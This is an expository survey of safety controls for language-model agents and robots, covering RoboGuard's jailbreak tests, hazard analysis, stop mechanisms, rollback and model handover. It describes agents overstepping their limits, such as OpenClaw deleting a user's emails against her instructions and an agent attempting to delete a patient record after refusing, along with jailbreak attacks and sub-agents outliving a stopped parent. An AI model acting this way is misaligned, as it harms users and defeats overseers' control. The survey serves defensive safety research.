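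This idea is useful because it turns a semantic fact, that the pan is hot, into a distance that a physical filter can enforce. However, the numbers are illustrative, and something still has to recognise that the pan is hot. The paper makes a good case that today's layers leave gaps, but it does not test the proposed combination. Kim and colleagues also note that models from different companies may share training data, so a model that reviews plans may share the planner's mistakes.

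### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built and tested a layer called RoboGuard that writes a new hazard list for each place the robot enters. It works as follows:

1. The designer supplies a description of the robot's commands and three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
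2. The robot's mapping software supplies a map of the surroundings and the objects in them.
3. A language model applies each rule to the map and writes precise constraints, such as a ban on entering a particular area. This model does not receive the user's instructions, so a malicious user cannot address it directly.
4. A separate program checks the robot's plan against the constraints. If the plan breaks any of them, the program substitutes one that satisfies them all.

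The researchers used GPT-4o both to plan the robot's actions and to write the constraints. They tried to make the robot carry out seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit, knocking a shelf onto a bystander and secretly watching someone. They used ten wordings of each, for a total of 70 prompts, and tested every prompt in a small indoor, a large indoor and an outdoor simulation, for 210 trials per type of attack.

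| Attack | Harmful plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request in a template designed to defeat the model's training | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, a program that searches for prompts the robot will obey | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |

RoboGuard did not prevent any of the safe tasks in the test. The researchers also ran 35 harmful prompts on a real wheeled robot, where RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. They attribute the better result on hardware to the harder situations they could create in simulation.

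The paper proves that the final plan always satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The failures therefore came from constraints that were missing or wrong. In some trials, for example, the model had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. In the office-building tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% of the time when it did not.

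RoboGuard greatly reduces the risk, but its guarantee covers only the hazards its language model recognises. The tests cannot show how well it handles hazards its designers did not think of, because the designers chose all seven tested behaviours in advance. An attacker may also try more than once. If each attack had an independent 5.2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attacks would succeed would be about two in three. McDermid and colleagues point out that AI models have failure rates in the tens of percent in tests, while safety engineering aims for one failure in a million hours or less. They add that nobody can say what failure rate is acceptable without knowing how people will use the system.

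### Three claims that become checkable at different times

In one trial on the real robot, an attacker told it to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore at first because there was nobody on its map. Once the robot had found someone, RoboGuard generated a constraint that kept the robot away from them. This check needed information that the robot did not have when it received the instruction.

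Bensalem and colleagues base their three-layer argument on this kind of delay. The layers check three claims, called semantic safety, operational safety and dynamical safety. In their care robot example, the semantic check rejects a plan to enter rooms during rest periods without permission. The operational check compares the surroundings with the conditions for which the robot is certified, and blocks a visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The dynamical check makes the robot wait when a resident steps into the corridor.

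The paper's main proof considers each way of merging two of these checks. A check that takes place before the robot has any sensor data cannot establish that Room 15 is free. If the operational check continues during the movement, the motion controller has no settled decision about the surroundings to rely on. A single component could carry out all three checks in order, but the paper counts this as three layers with hidden boundaries. Its case for making the boundaries visible is that inspectors could then measure each layer separately:

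P(safe) = P(semantic) × P(operational, given semantic) × P(dynamical, given both)

If each factor is 0.99, the whole system is safe 97% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these factors reliably for language-model agents, because each step depends on the previous ones. Someone would also have to re-estimate them after every model change.

The proof rests on three premises. Authorisation must come before any observation, because physical actions are generally irreversible. Operational safety depends on an observation that is unavailable beforehand. Dynamical safety depends on a path that does not exist until the robot moves. The proof needs the third premise to arrive at three layers, but that premise does not fit the refund agent. A payment either goes out or it does not, so a controller has no movement to correct along the way. A long task unfolds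 over time, but the layer can repeat the same check with fresh records before each call.

The first premise is also weaker for software. A single layer can check both authorisation and current conditions before any money moves, much as Agent-C does. However, some reads are harmful in themselves, such as opening a medical file without permission, so the check has to come before the read. For a purely digital agent, the argument supports checking every consequential action against current information before it happens, but does not show that three layers are necessary.

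The definition of semantic safety also has a problem. The paper treats it as something a layer can decide before observing the world, but whether it makes sense to put a toy on a stove depends on whether the stove is hot. The operational layer could cover such cases, since its certified conditions include physical, social and institutional circumstances, but someone would still have to list those conditions. The architecture helps designers decide when to check for a hazard, but not which hazards to check for.

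Bensalem and colleagues respond to alternative views by arguing that safety training complements separate safety layers but is unlikely to replace them, because certification needs a structure that inspectors can examine. They argue that a yes-or-no guarantee can't cover the whole system because neither language models nor the real world is predictable enough. They limit their proposal to agents with enough time to plan, since three checks may be too slow for fast control. They also concede that their framework has no theory of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. None of these replies covers agents that don't move physically.

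Bensalem and colleagues also cite a 2024 benchmark in which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, and the agents did worse on behaviour than on the content of their answers. Because of its age, the benchmark is weak evidence about current models, and they call the results consistent with their argument rather than proof of it.

### Giving the agent a narrower job

The obvious response is to give the agent a fixed job and analyse that job. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. No attacker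 is involved, and each tool works as intended.

The analysis adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding harm that arises from how a system's parts interact. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects, including people who only receive its emails, and asks what each of them values. The opposite of each value is a possible loss, such as a loss of privacy through a leak. The analyst then works out what behaviour could cause each loss and turns the important cases into requirements, and then into rules that a program can enforce.

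For the calendar, one rule hides the details of an event from anyone not attending it, and anything the agent derives from private information is also private. The colleague is attending the meeting but not the medical appointment, so the email to him may not mention the appointment. The layer can enforce this by checking the list of attendees, without knowing anything about diseases, even though the harm seemed to depend on the meaning of the message. This is the best reason to think that a narrow job can restore a closed list of hazards, since the approach works for some hazards that depend on meaning as well as for numerical ones.

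Once the agent has read the entire calendar, anything it writes might contain private information, so the strictest version of the rule blocks all emails after the agent has listed the events. This conflicts with another requirement, to tell attendees about changes. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events before the agent writes, or using approved templates. In uncertain cases, the layer can ask the user. They checked a formal model of the design with a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a certain length. The program found leaks without the rules and none with them. They have not yet built the layer that would enforce the rules on a working agent, and it would need reliable labels showing which data is private.

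*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a language-model tool that helps engineers analyse hazards. The paper treats the model, the program that validates its output and the engineer on call as parts of one system. The hazards it finds include an unlogged model call and a report emailed with errors still in it. Each hazard leads to a constraint, and the analysis produces 29 principles, 21 for the tool's output and eight for the system around it. The list can be this specific because the tool has one purpose and its makers control each step.

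Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose a narrow agent, arguing that general-purpose agents are hard to secure because their wide scope makes precise safety requirements difficult to write. The model underneath a narrow agent has the same problem. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition in which a general-purpose model is one created without explicit consideration of the final system. By this definition, its makers have no particular use to analyse.

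They can still test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. McDermid and colleagues call this upstream safety, in contrast to the downstream analysis of a product in use. Engineers sometimes analyse a component before they know where it will go, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric car motor, because the analyst has to consider every arrangement a car might use, such as a motor at each wheel or one on the rear axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

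A claim that such a model is safe also needs to specify what would show it to be false. A ladder has a rated load, which doesn't make it stronger but lets a tester find out whether it fails. Without a definition of unsafe behaviour for a model, testers have nothing definite to measure. Adversarial testing is still valuable without a complete standard, because people can recognise many dangerous outputs when they see them, and any failure they find shows that the system is dangerous in at least one way. But when testers find no failures, the result is informative only if people know which failures they looked for.

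McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two kinds of analysis. Tests of a general-purpose model would identify broad classes of failure, such as poor performance in unfamiliar conditions. The people building a product would then work out what each class means for their product. For a self-driving car moving from France to Germany, they would ask whether the road signs differ and whether the car could misread them. For the refund agent, if tests showed that the model sometimes follows instructions hidden in documents, they would ask which documents the agent reads and where it can send money.

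Habli and colleagues place this connection in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. One part of the case covers claims about the general-purpose model, and another covers the hazards of the complete system. The model's makers therefore do not have to foresee every use, but much of the work falls to whoever deploys the model. McDermid and colleagues describe their method as a research proposal and doubt that people could do the analysis by hand at the scale and speed of AI development. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that an AI company start by assigning one or two people to analyse a single threat and publishing its method.

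Giving an agent a narrow job makes a complete hazard list possible only if the agent cannot act outside that job. The model inside the refund agent can still write software or give medical advice, whatever its instructions say. The shop can remove the agent's command shell access, restrict its access to customer records and replace free text with approved replies. Each step removes hazards from the table, but also some of the flexibility that led the shop to choose a language model. If the shop later adds a tool, it has to redo the hazard analysis, as a factory does when it puts a different gripper on a robot arm.

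## Stopping a software agent and undoing its actions

Even an agent with a narrow job and a careful hazard list will sometimes do something harmful, and then someone has to stop it. Unlike a robot arm, whose motor torque can be cut, a software agent has no single supply to shut off. Part of its work may be running on other companies' computers, where it can continue after the agent has shut down.

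### Four kinds of stop

Suppose an employee of the online shop notices that the refund agent is paying the wrong amounts and presses a stop button in the chat window. The model stops writing text, so it makes no more tool calls. But if the agent has just sent a refund request, the payment service will still pay the refund.

The employee could instead end the process by having the operating system shut down the program that runs the agent. The program can then send nothing more. But jobs it scheduled on other machines will still start, and a series of updates may be left half finished, for example with an order cancelled but not refunded. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it ends, so the employee may have to switch that feature off first.

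Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that launched them is stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but its sub-agents continue unseen. The paper attributes this to a gap in how the operator tracks its agents, and recommends that interrupting a parent agent also interrupt its sub-agents.

Revoking an agent's credentials blocks its requests at the service that receives them. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the agent's right to use a service. Once the shop revokes the agent's token, the payment service rejects new requests that carry it, even if nobody can reach the agent's process. The service may still pay a refund it accepted earlier, because it may not check the token a second time. The agent may also have used the token to obtain another credential that remains valid.

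Finally, the employee can ask other services to cancel work that the agent has already sent them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that such a cancellation is only a request under two common standards, the Model Context Protocol for connecting agents to tools and the Agent2Agent protocol for connecting agents to each other. The receiving service may be too far into the work to stop. The paper also cites tests of agent frameworks in which tasks kept running after a cancellation or ran a second time.

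| Kind of stop | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the model's output | New tool calls from that conversation | Calls already sent, sub-agents, scheduled jobs |
| Ending the process | The program on that machine | Queued jobs, sub-agents elsewhere, scheduled jobs |
| Revoking credentials | New requests that use those credentials | Accepted requests, other credentials derived from them |
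| Cancelling work sent to others | Jobs that the receiving service can still abandon | Jobs past that point, and jobs that nobody has listed |

A complete halt may require all four. Revoking credentials is usually a good first step because it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. But if cancelling a job requires the same credential, revoking it also prevents the employee from cancelling the job, so the employee needs a separate credential for emergencies.

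### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent that was sorting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. Instead, it began moving hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive. She told it to stop in several messages from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and killed all the processes.

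Yue says the size of the inbox triggered compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program compacts it by replacing the earlier part with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares the process to the lossy compression of an image. The instruction had been part of the planner's input, and nothing outside the planner enforced it. Compaction would not have affected a permission setting that let the agent read email but not move it.

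Her stop messages had the same weakness, because they were also text for the model to interpret. OpenClaw reportedly has a fixed stop command as well. A user quoted in PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* said that the single word "stop" aborts the current task, and that the user has to repeat it if other tasks are queued. Yue's screenshots show variations such as "do not do that", but not the word on its own. A person in a hurry may not remember the exact wording, so a stop control should be a button that works outside the conversation.

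Afterwards the agent wrote an apology and saved the approval rule in a memory file. Saving the rule probably helps, because the file survives compaction, but the rule is still an instruction that the model may fail to follow.

The press reports are based on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer allows that the incident may not have been real. The damage may also have been smaller than the headlines suggest, because email programs usually keep archived messages indefinitely and trashed ones for some time, so a user can often restore both.

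### Checking that everything has stopped

Yue could see when her inbox stopped changing, but a company whose agent works through several outside services can't check so easily. Zhu and Wang give an example in which the controller receives a confirmation of cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees that the process has exited. All three signs are accurate, but the agent had earlier reserved something with an outside provider and left a message in a queue. A remote worker program then picks up the message and completes the reservation.

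Shutting down the worker would not be a good solution either, because it may also be doing legitimate work for someone else. Zhu and Wang therefore trace each action to the authority behind it and retire one authority at a time. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A central ledger retires the agent's authority, after which nobody can issue new credentials under it.
2. Each service installs a fence, a check that rejects any later action that depends on the retired authority.
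3. Each service accounts for everything that it accepted under that authority before the fence went up.
4. A coordinator matches the messages that each service sent with those that the others received.
5. An independent program checks the records and reports that the authority is quiescent, that it is not, or that the result is indeterminate.

"Quiescent" means that no further action can take effect under the retired authority. Messages must be matched because two services can both be idle while a message is travelling between them. One may report an empty queue just before sending a job, and the other just before receiving it. If a service does not answer in time, the result is indeterminate, because the work may still be running.

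In the tests, a job the agent had scheduled earlier still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that retired the authority without installing fences. It did not take effect in either of the two runs that combined retirement with fences. The tests used no real service providers, so they show that the logic works but not how many companies would support it. A service that offers no way to query or block its pending work can never contribute to a positive result.

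Ordinary products offer much simpler controls. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented stop option: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the operator can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The operator may therefore hesitate to stop one faulty agent, because all the others would stop too.

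The index covers documentation up to the end of 2025, and its researchers did not test the controls. A product may therefore have a stop button even if the index describes none, and a documented button may not also stop queued jobs.

### A stopping distance for software

A robot covers some distance before it stops, and an agent can do some damage. One way to estimate that damage is to adapt the robot calculation. The following formula is an illustrative construction, not an established measure:

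exposure = r × L × (t_d + t_s) + Q

Here r is the number of harmful actions per second, L is the largest loss from one action, t_d is the time it takes to detect the problem, and t_s is the time it takes to stop the agent. Q is the loss from queued actions, which take effect even after the stop.

Suppose a faulty agent at a larger retailer pays five refunds a second, each of at most $200. Its operator needs 30 seconds to detect the fault and 10 seconds to revoke the agent's credentials. Another 50 refunds are already in the payment queue.

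exposure = 5 × $200 × (30 + 10) + 50 × $200 = $50,000

Halving the detection time would save $15,000. Revoking the credentials instantly would save $10,000, and so would emptying the queue. But if the operator took an hour to notice, the exposure would rise to $3.62 million, and stopping the agent faster after that would make almost no difference.

A failure is easiest to detect when the agent stops sending signals. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, requires each agent to send a regular signal called a heartbeat. If nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals, which allows for one lost signal and some network delay, the server marks the agent as unreachable. With a 10-second interval, this takes 25 seconds. The server has to make this judgement because a failed agent cannot be relied on to report its own failure. An agent that is paying the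 wrong amounts may still send every heartbeat on time, so the retailer also has to check the payments.

Heartbeats can also limit how long sub-agents keep working after their parent has stopped. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes sub-agent credentials that remain valid only while the parent regularly proves it is still running. If the proofs stop, the credentials expire within a known time, provided the clocks and keys work as assumed.

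A time limit alone gives little protection against a fast agent. An agent that issues five $200 refunds a second can pay out $60,000 before a 60-second credential expires. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a proposal to limit the number of operations instead. A credential that allows 20 refunds would limit the loss to $4,000, however fast the agent works.

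A cap at the payment gateway, the service that releases the money, gives a similar guarantee for the agent's total payments. If the cap is $5,000, the gateway pays 25 of the faulty refunds and rejects the rest, including those in the queue. The cap takes effect after five seconds, 25 seconds before anyone notices the fault. It works without anyone detecting the fault, regardless of the agent's speed or the length of the queue.

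If the cap resets daily, a fault that nobody notices for a week can cost $35,000, so detection is still useful, but the operator now has hours to find the fault. Once faulty refunds reach the day's cap, honest customers also have to wait. The retailer therefore has to set the cap somewhat above its normal daily refunds, which may be far more than $5,000.

The formula works for refunds because each one has a maximum value, but it is of little use for emails because nobody can put a reliable upper limit on L.

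### Commit points, rollback and compensating actions

Whether the operator can undo an action depends on whether the action has passed its commit point, the moment after which the system that issued it can no longer cancel it. Some everyday examples are:

| Action | Commit point | Remedy before it | Remedy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an order record | The database makes the change permanent | Discard the change | Restore a backup or enter a correction |
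| Paying a refund | The gateway releases the money | Cancel the payment | Ask the customer to return it |
| Sending an email | The shop's mail server passes it on | Delete it from the outbox | Send a correction |
| Deleting a file | The last recoverable copy disappears | Restore the copy | None |

Databases handle the first case with transactions, which are groups of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. When a customer returns a lamp, for example, the agent has to mark the order as returned and add one lamp to the stock. If the agent's process ends after the first change, the database discards that change, so the order and the stock still agree. An ordinary transaction covers only changes within the database, so it cannot include an email or a bank transfer.

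Rollback means restoring an earlier recorded state. If a shop's agent enters the wrong prices on Wednesday, the shop can restore Tuesday's price list from a backup. But this also erases any correct changes that employees made on Wednesday, and customers may already have bought goods at the wrong prices.

A compensating action is a new action that offsets a committed one. Suppose a shop's agent refunds a customer €400 for a €40 lamp. The shop can ask the customer to return the extra €360, but the customer may refuse or may have spent the money. An email is even harder to compensate for, because a correction cannot make the recipient forget the first message.

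Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to use compensating actions in *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with long database tasks that would block other users if each ran as a single transaction. A saga divides the task into shorter transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and the developer writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that the system may have to undo. The system then aims for one of two results:

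- every step succeeds: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- the task fails after step j, and the system compensates in reverse order: T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

To replace the broken lamp, the agent might reserve a new one, book a courier and then charge the customer for express delivery. If the charge fails, the saga cancels the courier and releases the lamp, but this doesn't undo every effect of the earlier steps. While the lamp was reserved, another customer may have found it out of stock and bought one elsewhere. The courier may also charge a cancellation fee.

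A saga works best when its irreversible steps come last. The agent should tell the customer that a new lamp is on its way only after the reservation, the booking and the charge have succeeded. Compensating actions can also fail, so the system has to record them and retry any that fail.

Garcia-Molina and Salem assumed that developers knew the steps in advance, but a language model chooses them as it goes. Developers can still write a compensating action for each tool with a narrow purpose, such as "release this reservation" for "reserve this item". They cannot write one for a command shell, because the right compensation depends on which program the agent ran and what it changed.

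Sometimes the safety layer can simply delay the commit point. Suppose the retailer's gateway holds each refund for 60 seconds before it pays. The operator detects the fault after 30 seconds and revokes the credentials 10 seconds later. At that moment no faulty refund has gone out, and the operator has 20 seconds to cancel the 200 refunds that the agent has made and the 50 that were in the queue. In general, no money is lost if:

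holding time > detection time + stop time + cancelling time

Customers will hardly notice an extra minute before a refund. Even a day's delay might be acceptable and would give the retailer time to compare all the payments with its order records. Holding a call is less practical when the agent needs the result before it can continue.

### What existing systems can restore

Few published systems offer rollback. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information, but only 27 offered any form of rollback. The 27 include systems that restore an agent's own memory and systems that compensate for an unfinished series of steps. Even fewer can reverse effects on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues do not claim to have included every work, but the difference is large enough to indicate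 that researchers have put more effort into retrieval than into rollback.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42% reported that agent failures had cost them revenue.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent design that records the existing state before a destructive action so that the system can restore it. A trusted program that the agent cannot modify does the recording, since a faulty agent might otherwise skip the step or overwrite the copy.

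Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save checkpoints, which are records of an agent's state from which it can later resume. They distinguish three types:

- Some checkpoints save the agent framework's own information, such as the conversation, the results so far and the steps that remain. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, work this way.
- Others save the project files that the agent is editing. The agents Hermes and Cline do this, and may also restore part of the conversation or task history.
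- The most extensive save the files and memory of a whole virtual computer, including the programs running on it. E2B, a service that provides such computers, offers this type.

An agent's checkpoints don't save the bank's records or a customer's inbox. Restoring even a complete checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but leaves everything outside it unchanged, and that combination may never have existed before. For example, the agent's record might show that a refund is still due when the customer already has the money, and the agent may then pay it again.

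A mismatch can also arise inside the system if it restores only part of the agent's state. In an example by Wu and colleagues, a coding agent removes malware from a set of files, scans them and records that they are clean. If someone then restores the old files but keeps the agent's later memory, the agent has a record of a successful scan for files that contain malware. The files and the record are both genuine but come from different times. Wu and colleagues tested five systems on 347 recorded tasks each and found such problems repeatedly across all three types of checkpoint.

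A payment service can avoid paying a refund twice by giving each refund a unique number and ignoring repeats. But Ding and colleagues note that a restored agent may write a slightly different request the second time, which the service treats as new. The safety layer should therefore derive the number from the order and the claim instead of having the model generate one. It should also keep its record of completed payments outside the checkpoint, so that restoring the agent does not erase the record.

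### Failing open and failing closed

The safety layer can also fail. If the order database is down, the layer cannot compare a refund with the price of the lamp. A layer that fails open lets the refund through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it. Tallam recommends failing closed for agents in companies, so that an action goes ahead only if every relevant control has approved it. This follows another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, fail-safe defaults.

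Failing open is often reasonable for websites. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* that web service operators may leave a partly installed update running after an error, because an interruption would usually do more harm. They argue that a robot should not do the same, since a half-installed grasping program could move the arm dangerously while the operator decides what to do.

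The experiment concerned updates that go live for a trial period before the system records them as successful. In the fail-open version, an error during the trial could leave the new software running even though the record showed that the update had failed. The alternative version prepares a rollback routine before the software changes and sets a deadline for the trial. If an error occurs, the routine restores the old software before the system records the result. If the restoration also fails, the system records that too, so that a person knows to investigate.

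Qin and colleagues deliberately caused 1,200 errors at 12 points in the process. The record matched the running software in all 600 trials with rollback, but in only 200 of the 600 trials of the fail-open version. At every point, 95% of recoveries took less than half a second. The researchers built both versions themselves and did not measure accidents. The guarantee does not cover a crash of the whole computer during the rollback. Still, preparing the reversal before making a change is a useful rule for software agents, and a shop could apply it to any change to an order record.

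Failing closed also has drawbacks. An attacker who can overload the order database could block every refund. With a fail-open layer, the same attacker could remove the check on every refund, which seems worse. For other actions, failing closed may be the worse choice. If an agent passes emergency messages to a doctor, blocking them whenever a spam check is unavailable could do more harm than letting some spam through. A shop might reasonably let its agent look up delivery dates, but not pay money, when the check isn't working.

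### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to intervene. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of this rule as amended up to 27 July 2026. Under paragraph 4(e), overseers must be able to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button, so that it halts "in a safe state". Under paragraph 4(d), they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so providers have some freedom in how to comply.

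The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. The second is systems in products that already require an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. An agent that only pays refunds for an online shop would probably fall outside both groups.

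The requirement does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

Article 14 does not define "safe state". The purpose of oversight under the article is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which suggests judging the state by what it means for the people affected. Stopping the software without corrupting any data would be enough on a narrow reading, but may not be enough by that standard.

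Stopping an agent can leave a hazard in place even when its process ends cleanly. For example, if an agent that screens job applications has wrongly rejected half of the applicants and notified them, stopping it doesn't reverse those rejections. The other half may miss the interviews if nobody takes over the screening before the deadline.

The definition used for robots is stricter than the narrow reading, because it requires the hazard to be absent and to stay absent without help from the planner. Applied to software, it might include these conditions:

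- no credential of the agent or its sub-agents still works;
- every job that the agent sent out is finished, cancelled or on a list for a person to deal with;
- no half-finished task is harming someone who is waiting for the rest;
- no change that the agent made remains dangerous, such as a database left open to the internet.

Zhu and Wang's procedure could help confirm that the credentials no longer work and that no job is unaccounted for. They state that it does not show whether the business task is complete. It also does not reverse any of the agent's actions. Someone who understands the task has to decide whether a half-finished process or a lasting change is harmful. If the agent has already leaked personal data, stopping it cannot meet the last condition.

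A provider can make these conditions much easier to meet by delaying the point at which the agent's actions take effect. For example, the screening agent could save each rejection as a draft until a recruiter releases it. Pressing the stop button would then leave no applicant wrongly rejected, although the recruiter would still have to read the remaining applications before the deadline.

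## What takes over when an agent is stopped

Stopping an agent often leaves a task half done, and something has to deal with the rest. In a robot, a fallback that engineers have already checked takes over. Software agents have no standard equivalent. Many refuse to go on, and some pass the task to a person or another model. Researchers have also trained language models to steer an agent out of danger.

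### When refusing is safe

Refusing to answer is a good fallback for a chatbot in almost any conversation because it leaves the world much as it was. The user may have needed the answer, but the chatbot has not started anything that will get worse while it is silent.

An agent in the middle of a task has usually changed something already. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to replace the password that its website uses to reach the payment service. The agent cancels the old password, and a safety check then flags the next command because it handles credentials. Refusing at the start would have done no harm, but if the agent refuses to continue now, the website has no working password and the shop cannot take payments until an employee fixes it.

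Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, point out that an AI system can cause an accident by refusing to steer a fast car that is approaching an obstacle. In one of their example scenes, the car travels at 10 m/s and the first obstacle is 26 m away, so the car would reach it in 2.6 seconds if it were straight ahead.

Developers can sometimes arrange a task so that stopping the agent is safe at every step. If the payment service accepts two passwords at once, the agent can install and test the new one before it cancels the old one. The website then keeps working wherever the agent stops. The car has no equivalent, because it keeps moving when its software stops.

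An agent that refuses a request in writing may still make tool calls to carry it out, so a refusal also has to stop those calls. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". One agent replied that this was unethical and illegal, then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. Several models behaved similarly. The study used only four tasks and older models such as GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how common the problem is now. But the result is a good reason to have the safety layer block the calls itself.

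Some layers give the agent another chance. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the guardrail returns a blocked action with a short reason, and the agent proposes a new one. After a fixed number of attempts, the task ends and counts as a failure. The guardrail in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets the agent choose between refusing and revising, then checks any revised call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) itself searches for a change to the agent's call that keeps the user's intent, then proves that the changed call obeys the rules.

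These methods suit mistakes that need only a small correction, such as €400 for €40. A larger change of plan can create a new hazard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) examines agents that work around a failed protection service and so lose the protection. For example, if the program that removes customers' names from a report is down, an agent might send the report with the names still in it. The paper's system, ARGUS, attaches the original security requirements to the new plan and checks them again when a sensitive action takes effect. In its tests, ARGUS prevented every loss of protection that the researchers observed.

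### Handing over to a person

According to *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), many agent guardrails can only allow or block an action, which leaves the user to handle cases where neither is appropriate. The paper's own guardrail can also ask the user, as a separate response from refusing.

A person can find out things that a safety layer cannot, for instance by asking the customer for a photograph of the broken lamp. Handing over to a person works for a refund because it can wait until morning. In the car, a person would have to notice the alarm, look at the road and steer within 2.6 seconds.

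The person also needs to know what the agent has already done. An employee who takes over the password task may look for the wrong fault if they don't know that the agent has already cancelled the old password. The safety layer should supply this information from its own log of tool calls, because the agent's summary may be incomplete.

### Handing over to a less capable model

Handover between models is now a commercial feature. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with this feature in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that classifiers check for certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the latest model in the less capable Opus series (Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the app tells the user.

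Which model takes over now depends on the original model and the subject of the request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 pass flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 passes flagged requests about biology and about developing advanced language models to Opus 5. Both models block attempts to extract their internal reasoning, and no other model takes over.

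Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that flagged biology requests to Fable 5 now go to Opus 5 because that model cannot give a malicious user as much help. This is a sensible fallback for misuse, where the danger is what the answer enables someone to do. It works rather like a speed cap on a robot, limiting how much the system can do in a risky area. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

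The design looks like Simplex, but a Simplex system switches when the machine might leave the recoverable region, while Anthropic's classifiers look for risky content in the user's request and in everything the model reads, including files and web pages. A document that an agent opens halfway through a harmless task can therefore trigger the switch, but a €400 refund for a €40 lamp probably would not. A crash would not trigger it either. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, states that an overload or server error on the first model just returns an error.

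Nobody has verified the second model, Opus 4.8, in the Simplex sense. Anthropic tested it and judged, but did not prove, that the catastrophic risks of releasing it remained low with its safeguards in place. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems and may refuse the request too. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded, the first model's refusal stands.

The handover preserves only part of the work on a task already under way. When a classifier interrupts a reply that is being sent piece by piece, the second model continues from the text written so far but does not receive any unfinished tool call. If the application was waiting for a complete reply, the second model starts that reply again. It still has the earlier conversation, except for Opus 5.5's private reasoning, which Anthropic's system removes because Opus 4.8 cannot read it.

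A fallback that limits misuse is not necessarily good at getting a system out of a half-finished state. Anthropic chose Opus 4.8 because it is less capable in cybersecurity, which could make it worse at finishing tasks like the password task. It might well finish that one, since it could see from the conversation that the old password was gone.

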